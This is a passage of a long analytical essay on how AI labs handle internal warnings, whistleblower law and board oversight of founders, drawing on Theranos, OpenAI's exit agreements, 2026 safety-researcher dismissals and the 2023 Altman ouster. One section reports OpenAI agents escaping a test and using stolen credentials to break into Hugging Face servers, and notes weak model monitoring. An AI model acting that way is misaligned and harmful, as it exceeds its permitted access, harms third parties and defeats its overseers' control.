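Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a weakness in how warnings reached OpenAI's board. The chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities, and only had to consult the board about them. The board then relied on that group, and on the testing team beneath it, to learn when to overrule the chief executive. Caputo proposed borrowing from the US Federal Reserve, where governors serve long terms and a president can't dismiss them without cause. OpenAI's board would ratify appointments to the group, protect its members from removal, fund it separately and hear from it directly. He accepted that this would slow the company down.

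Caputo's proposal would help with dangers that the safety team sees, but other people may notice a danger first. In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reports that two members of Congress raised this test in a letter, among several lapses. An engineer working with a partner company may be the only person at a lab who knows that a model is already in use.

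### Who exposes wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

Employees did well by comparison, but 17 per cent is low for the people closest to the facts. What happened to them afterwards helps explain the low figure. In 82 per cent of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money also made a difference. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees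 exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in industries where such lawsuits were not available. An AI researcher who reports a dangerous model can't expect such a reward, and may have millions of dollars in shares to lose.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys investigators every two years about cases they have worked on. The 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, and about half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit, the next most common source, uncovered 14 per cent. Most of the cases were thefts by staff. The median loss was $500,000 when the culprit was an owner or executive and $60,000 when it was an ordinary employee.

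Both sources leave out undiscovered frauds, so they can't show how often employees kept quiet. They also deal with fraud, which is easier to recognise than an unsafe model. A tester who finds an alarming result may be unsure what it means, which makes it more important that somebody other than the founder hears the tester out.

### Theranos

Employees of Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, warned a director, but it didn't help. The company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. She controlled almost all the votes and had filled the board with eminent people who knew little about laboratory medicine, including the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. The journalist John Carreyrou tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018).

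Tyler Shultz, George's grandson, worked at Theranos and came to believe it was misrepresenting the accuracy of its tests. In early 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name to ask about the company's quality checks, and an official replied that the practice he described sounded like cheating. In April he emailed his concerns to Holmes, who forwarded the email to her deputy, Sunny Balwani. Balwani replied contemptuously, and Shultz resigned. He and a colleague, Erika Cheung, also explained the problem to his grandfather, who continued to believe Holmes.

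Shultz then became a source for Carreyrou at the Wall Street Journal. Theranos's lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days, and the Journal published its first article in October. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that one of its laboratories put patients in immediate jeopardy. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

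Theranos went on testing patients for almost a year and a half between Tyler Shultz's email to Holmes and the federal inspection. George Shultz didn't need a hotline, because he could question his grandson directly. But he weighed the word of two junior employees against that of a founder he admired, as Rigpa's trustees had done with complaints about Sogyal, and he didn't get an outside expert to examine the machines. A reporting channel must therefore lead to someone who can test a claim without relying on the founder's opinion of it. Cheung, unlike staff at a US AI lab, could also write to an agency with the power to enter the laboratory and the expertise to judge its work.

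### Designing the channel

A lab should accept reports from anyone who learns of a problem through work connected to it, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and the outside firms that test its models. The person who knows most may not be an employee. The lab should also accept second-hand reports, because a colleague often has less to fear from reporting than the victim or witness does. Stubben and Welch, two accounting researchers who have studied hotline records, found that companies confirmed second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones. Managers nonetheless tend to dismiss second-hand reports as gossip.

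The policy then has to define which concerns count as reports. Most corporate policies cover breaches of law and of the company's code, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may involve neither. An AI lab's policy should add serious danger to the public, breaches of the lab's own safety rules, pressure to change a test result, and misleading statements to directors. Employees should need only a reasonable belief, since proof usually depends on documents they can't see. The policy should cover a claim that the founder told staff to leave failed tests out of a summary, but not a general view that AI is too dangerous to build, which belongs in a staff debate like the ones Vendrov took part in at Anthropic.

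Each report should go to two people at once so that one person can't stop it alone, as the RZIM director did by leaving the binder closed. One could be a director who doesn't owe the seat to the founder, and the other an outside lawyer or ombudsman whom the board hires and pays. The company's general counsel and head of personnel are poor choices because both usually answer to the chief executive. At Anthropic, the director could come from the board's safety and risk committee, and at OpenAI it could be Kolter. Either director would need a technical adviser, for the same reason George Shultz did.

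Reports about the founder need a separate rule that applies automatically, because recipients who must decide in each case whether to tell the founder will feel pressure to do so out of courtesy. The rule should keep the founder from seeing the report, learning who made it or choosing the investigator, and it should also apply to the founder's relatives and close deputies. At Anthropic, for example, it would have to cover Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to brief their officers and directors on internal reports every quarter, but they don't have to brief an officer or director on a report that accuses that person. A founder could still learn about accusations against a deputy through these briefings. The founder should hear the allegations and answer them once the investigators have secured the evidence.

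Retaliation is often milder than dismissal. At Pellam, the invented lab described earlier, the head of model testing kept her job and salary after asking for a delay, but she lost her access to the board. A ban on firing people who report would not have helped her. A stronger rule would require the director who receives reports to approve any dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or change of manager that affects an employee within two years of their report. Some employees might file a report because they expect to be fired for poor work, but the director could approve the dismissal the same week if the evidence is good.

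Deadlines matter more at an AI lab than at most companies. The EU's whistleblower directive gives an employer seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to say what it has done. That may be quick enough for an expenses fraud, but Tierney, Pellam's founder, has wanted to release a model in nine days. The recipients of a report about an imminent release should reply within a day and decide before the launch whether to ask the board for a delay. They should not be able to halt the release alone, because then every disagreement among the testers would block it.

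The recipients of a warning should also keep the person who raised it informed. SB 53 requires large developers to update that person monthly on the investigation. Updates make going to the press less tempting, because people who hear nothing tend to assume that nothing is happening. They also improve the investigation, since someone who learns that the lawyers have checked the wrong test results can point out the mistake.

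Finally, staff need a way to report concerns outside the company when the internal route fails or they have good reason to distrust it. Labs have legitimate secrets, including model weights and methods of attack that a criminal could copy, so they can't let employees share everything with anyone they choose. But they can name the public authorities to which employees may take any information without permission, and state in every contract that no confidentiality clause forbids this. A founder may object that these measures teach staff to go over his head, but they do so only in the few cases where he is the subject of the complaint or has refused to hear it.

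### Whether the channel works

A company with a well-written reporting policy may still have a hotline that nobody answers. In *Paper versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tried to submit allegations of misconduct through the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. About a fifth had an obstacle that would have hindered a real employee, such as a number or web address that didn't work. A director can repeat this test at a lab in an afternoon by submitting a harmless report and noting who replies, how soon, and whether the founder's office hears of it.

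The number of reports is harder to interpret. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports that employees of listed US companies made through NAVEX, a large supplier of hotlines. Companies whose staff used the system more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. Their 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, based on an earlier version of the work, put the difference at 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years. These figures compare companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

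The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both earn their employees' trust and give people fewer reasons to sue. But it is evidence against treating a lack of hotline reports as good news. If a lab with 3,000 employees tells its directors that nobody raised a safety concern all year, the directors should suspect that the reporting channel isn't working before they give the founder credit.

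### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them for life to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by declining to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

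Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then found that he had signed the 2023 founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, and that these documents allowed OpenAI to cancel it. This doesn't prove he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. The agreements had also discouraged people from warning anyone about the agreements themselves, which may be why the practice lasted until a journalist found it.

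In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, which they said were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI asking for proof that it wasn't silencing staff (Press Herald, 2024). Silence would matter because, according to the same article, employees had worried that OpenAI was rushing safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought letters from senators were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News.

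Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. It argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

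The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge when the other routes had failed. The signatories agreed that companies could protect trade secrets as long as there was a proper channel for concerns. A lab can therefore largely avoid the problem by building a channel that its staff trust. That October, OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns. It offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies.

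### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026, two days after it signed the White House Accord, in which leading labs promised to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

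OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a breach of trust and said its work required "a high degree of trust", but did not describe the violations further (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

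The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans, and said he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and is critical of OpenAI.

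These accounts are less contradictory than they look. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to tell it, and a company can enforce a rule sincerely after years of letting people ignore it. Disappearing messages don't settle the matter, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they can hide a leak just as well. Better evidence would be the written rules, the surviving messages, and what happened to other employees who talked to outside groups in the same way. OpenAI has not published that evidence and may have good reasons to keep some of it private, but an independent director could read it.

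On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and act in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They had already lost their jobs, so any review would have to reverse the dismissals instead of preventing them. If OpenAI had needed a director's approval to dismiss anyone whose work involves reporting on safety, it could have presented its evidence to the director first. That might have vindicated the company more convincingly than a statement on social media.

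Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter also pointed to a more basic failure. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

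If that account is right, the employees spoke up and the executives understood them, but the warning stopped with managers who wanted to keep to the schedule. A channel to the board could have carried it further. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, and announced that new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. But better monitors would not change what happens to the next warning that threatens a launch date.

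In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that the remaining employees draw their own conclusions. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's reason was false. A record of who proposed the dismissal, and when, would be more informative.

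### Leaving and speaking out

Jacob Coxon instead resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that one House Democrat wanted Congress to act "with urgency". According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify before New York City Council in October at the request of its speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

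Other things happened that month, including disclosures of further incidents with AI agents, so nobody can say how much difference Coxon made. His warning was mostly about where the technology is heading, which a former employee can discuss without revealing secrets. Someone who knows that a particular test failed will find it harder to warn people, because the useful part of the warning is confidential. Resigning also ends the employee's access, so although Coxon can tell the public what he thought in September, he can't tell a director what Anthropic is doing now.

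### What other labs promise

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, the company promised that such clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clauses existed.

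Under the same policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It had no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so employees would need to check which of these promises the current version contains.

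Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law. This general corporate code may not protect workers who report a danger that breaches none of these. In August 2025 xAI published a risk framework stating that employees may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. That addresses danger directly, although the word "imminent" could exclude a risk that a model will create in a year.

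OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which Meta refused to sign. The code lists signs of a healthy approach to risk, including telling workers every year how to contact the EU's AI Office and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about severe risks. A director at one of the three labs can ask to see its latest annual notice to workers.

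All of these are promises by the employer, and the employer usually decides whether it has kept them. Employees have firmer protection only where the law lets them take the dispute to a court or regulator.

### What the law protects

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
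| New York: RAISE Act and state labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, under the labour law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Labour law in force in this form since 2022; RAISE Act due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU: whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of listed EU laws | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
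| Federal: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a breach of federal law | Pending |

SB 53 is the most important of these for the labs in San Francisco, and its protection is narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law may not protect an engineer on a product team who stumbles on such a risk, because assessing risk isn't part of the engineer's job. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened other safeguards. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but that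 requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law.

New York protects whistleblowers more broadly, through its existing labour law. Legislators took whistleblower provisions out of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, because the labour law already covered dangers to the public. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies or when they reasonably fear physical harm or the destruction of evidence.

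The EU directive protects the widest range of people, and it shifts the burden of proof, so an employer who punishes someone for reporting must show that it had another reason. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It covers only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a lab that ignores one may well be in breach. The main limit for American staff is that a researcher in San Francisco can send a tip to the AI Office but would struggle to get a European court to undo a dismissal in California.

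A tester might believe that a model could help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers and injure perhaps twenty patients. California's SB 53 would protect her only if the damage could exceed $1 billion or the lab had broken SB 53. In New York she would have a strong claim, because the risk of injuring twenty patients is a substantial danger to public health. If the federal bill passed, she would have a similar claim in every state.

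Her protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. METR and Redwood Research are none of these, so SB 53 would not have protected an OpenAI researcher for warning one of them, even about a catastrophic risk. The three dismissed researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential, so their case doesn't depend on this gap, but a future case might. A lab that brings in outside evaluators can close the gap by stating in their contracts and in its own rules which staff may talk to them and about what.

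Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal bill the strongest proposal so far. It protects reports made internally or to government, and it bars contracts that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. Opponents of broad protection can reasonably worry that "substantial and specific danger" is vague for a technology on which experts disagree so much. But the law for federal employees has used the phrase for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

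Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported. If Congress does not pass the protections in some form before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce Grassley's bill.

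## Investigating and removing a founder

Once a warning gets past the founder, the directors have the harder jobs of finding out whether it is true and acting on it if it is. OpenAI's directors tried to do both in 2023, and dismissed Altman after two of the company's most senior executives told them he was deceiving people. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, and Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had far more votes than Altman, yet both lost their jobs for good.

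### What OpenAI's directors had heard

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three were insiders: Altman, Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year, which made removing Altman more feasible. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

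Much of the case against Altman came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his management and apparently gave it to him directly. She objected to constant changes of priority and to hearing his criticisms from other people. A year later she was passing screenshots to Sutskever. The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also wrote one about Brockman. He used disappearing emails. He didn't tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

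Sutskever had checked very little of this. In the memo, he accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, an update to OpenAI's main model, needed a safety review before release. The accusation depended on what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, had told Altman, but Sutskever never asked Kwon. He admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had also relied on Murati for claims that two earlier companies had pushed out Altman and Brockman. He didn't know whether the directors had interviewed the people he suggested in the memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

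The GPT-4 Turbo allegation was serious enough to deserve a proper check. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the 2026 trial as an expert hired by Musk's lawyers. According to the California news site Piedmont Exedra, he said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts.

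The directors had some evidence of their own. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the board was used to not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them. Murati said under oath that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said her concerns were entirely about management.

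A board can't oversee a company through someone it doesn't believe, so it may have grounds to act before it can prove any particular lie. It still needs to test what it has heard, and the need for secrecy made that difficult for OpenAI's directors, because a question to Kwon might have reached Altman within the hour. A board in that position could have an outside lawyer review how the company approves all its releases, which would give the lawyer an ordinary reason to question everyone involved without mentioning the founder.

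### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They were four of the six directors, so they had a majority without Altman and Brockman.

The board announced Altman's removal on Friday. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. It also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) repeats Brockman's account that Murati was the only executive outside the board who had known in advance. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

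Altman told the jury in 2026 that his dismissal blindsided him and was an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). He said the directors gave him little explanation beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She was right about charities in general, since a charity exists for its purpose and can sometimes serve it by closing. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which this was true, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them. To employees, Toner's remark meant that a director was willing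 to let their company be destroyed for reasons she hadn't given them.

By Saturday there were reports that the board wanted Altman back. That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the idea was soon dropped. He opposed the merger and said the other directors were much more open to it. He didn't know which side had approached the other.

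On Sunday D'Angelo looked for an arrangement the rest of the board would accept, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected it. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. They said in a second statement, which Field quotes, that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages overnight. He asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad".

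On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures that day from a staff of about 700. Field puts the eventual number above 750, by which time the press was reporting a staff of about 770. The signatories included Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever, who had signed Altman's dismissal four days earlier.

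Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman later told staff, in a message that OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

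### Why the dismissal didn't last

Many people blame the directors' silence. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what the lack of candour was, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Without a written explanation, investors and employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors they mostly didn't know. But silence doesn't explain Murati's behaviour. She had supplied much of the evidence, and she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The directors could hardly publish her screenshots without revealing that she had provided them.

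There is better evidence that the board lacked a successor who would defend its decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise the dismissal before she would serve, and was waiting to see how events turned out without realising that her own support could decide them. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and the staff letter complained that the board had replaced Murati as well as Altman. If Murati had told her colleagues on Friday what she had told the directors, a leader they knew would have been making the case for the dismissal. The board never secured her agreement to do this, though it might not have been enough.

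Money may have mattered too. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. The sale was unlikely to happen on those terms without Altman, and it went ahead after his return. Many employees therefore had a financial motive, though this doesn't show that they acted on it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nobody has published a comparison of whether employees who could sell shares signed the letter more readily than recent recruits who couldn't, and it could not have found much difference because more than nine in ten employees signed.

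Some of the support for Altman was plainly affection. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But the number of people who signed the letter overstates how many felt that way. Murati and Sutskever signed it after helping to build the case against him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she had signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

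Microsoft's offer helps explain why nearly all employees signed the letter even though their feelings were mixed. An engineer who slightly preferred Altman would normally have risked a salary and valuable shares by threatening to resign. Once Microsoft had promised everybody a job, making that threat carried little risk, and the greater risk was being one of the few people left at the company. Each new signature made staying look worse to those who had not yet signed.

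Each of these explanations has some support, but the lack of a committed successor and how easily staff could leave for Microsoft seem most important. A detailed statement from the directors would have helped most if someone the staff already followed had been willing to read it out.

The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that former directors Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in a May 2024 article for The Economist. They said that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff boded ill for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. Altman told the jury that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board, Lopatto (2026) reported. The jurors didn't have to decide whose account was right, because they found that Musk had sued too late.

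### Two inquiries compared

OpenAI began its investigation after reinstating Altman. The new board formed a special committee of Taylor and Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm examined Altman's dismissal, the complaints that had led to it, and other issues it came across. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about four hundred words.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. It criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The board, now Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, expressed full confidence in Altman and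 restored his seat.

These findings leave out the most important question, whether Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately described the old board's reasons, which means only that the directors believed he had not been candid. The finding that his conduct didn't require dismissal is also a weak defence, because hardly any conduct short of a serious crime requires a board to dismiss someone. Although the directors were not reacting to a particular unsafe product, they depended on Altman for information about every product, so their loss of trust in him was a safety problem even if each model so far had been harmless.

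OpenAI withheld the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, so readers can't tell which allegations the lawyers examined, what the witnesses said or whether anyone checked the GPT-4 Turbo story. In an article quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Taylor and Summers later replied to Toner and McCauley that their first step after the old board asked them to serve had been to commission an outside review. This is a fair answer to the charge that Altman chose who would judge him. But they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis they were there to end.

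Uber held its inquiry while its founder, Travis Kalanick, was still in charge. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote in a blog post that her manager had propositioned her and that the personnel department had declined to punish him because he performed well. Within days Kalanick announced that Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, would investigate the company's workplace with Tammy Albarrán, his colleague at the law firm Covington & Burling. Kalanick also assigned Uber's head of personnel and one of its in-house lawyers to the review. Two early investors, Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein, objected publicly that the company was using insiders to investigate itself.

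| | Uber (Holder) | OpenAI (WilmerHale) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it? | The company, with Kalanick announcing it; the board received the results | Two directors who had joined in the deal for Altman's return |
| When? | February to June 2017, before Kalanick left | December 2023 to March 2024, after Altman had returned |
| What did it cover? | Harassment, discrimination and how managers ran the company | The dismissal, the complaints behind it and related issues |
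| How much evidence? | More than 200 interviews and about 3 million documents | Dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents |
| What did the public see? | The recommendations, without the findings | A summary of the findings, without the report |
| What followed? | The board adopted every recommendation; Kalanick resigned a week after they came out | The board endorsed Altman and returned him to his seat |

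Holder's first recommendation was that Uber review Kalanick's responsibilities and give some to other people. The inquiry didn't call for his dismissal, but it gave directors and investors a reason to act that didn't depend on their personal opinion of him, and OpenAI's board never had such a reason.

When a board wants an inquiry, two or three directors who owe nothing to the founder should choose the lawyers, set the scope and receive the results, with no executive involved. Lawyers who have earned large fees from the company and hope for more are not much more independent than its own legal department. The inquiry also needs a technical expert when the dispute concerns a model.

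The timing of an inquiry is harder to settle. An inquiry held before the board decides can change its mind, whereas one held afterwards mostly tests a decision that people now want to defend. But a founder who stays at work during the inquiry can influence witnesses and rally staff. Paid leave with a fixed end date, perhaps four weeks, partly avoids both problems. It is less insulting than dismissal, it lets employees see how the company runs without the founder, and it allows the founder to return if the lawyers find nothing. Some founders would still treat it as a hostile act, so the board must be ready for the reaction OpenAI's directors faced.

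Companies have decent reasons for keeping reports private. Witnesses may have spoken in confidence, the founder might sue for defamation, and publishing lawyers' advice can make it available to opponents in other lawsuits. A board can still publish a list of the main allegations and say whether each was proved, disproved or impossible to determine. It should promise to do so at the start, before anyone knows whom the findings will embarrass. Employees would have learned more from a five-line list of this kind about Altman than from OpenAI's entire summary.

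### Kalanick and Neumann

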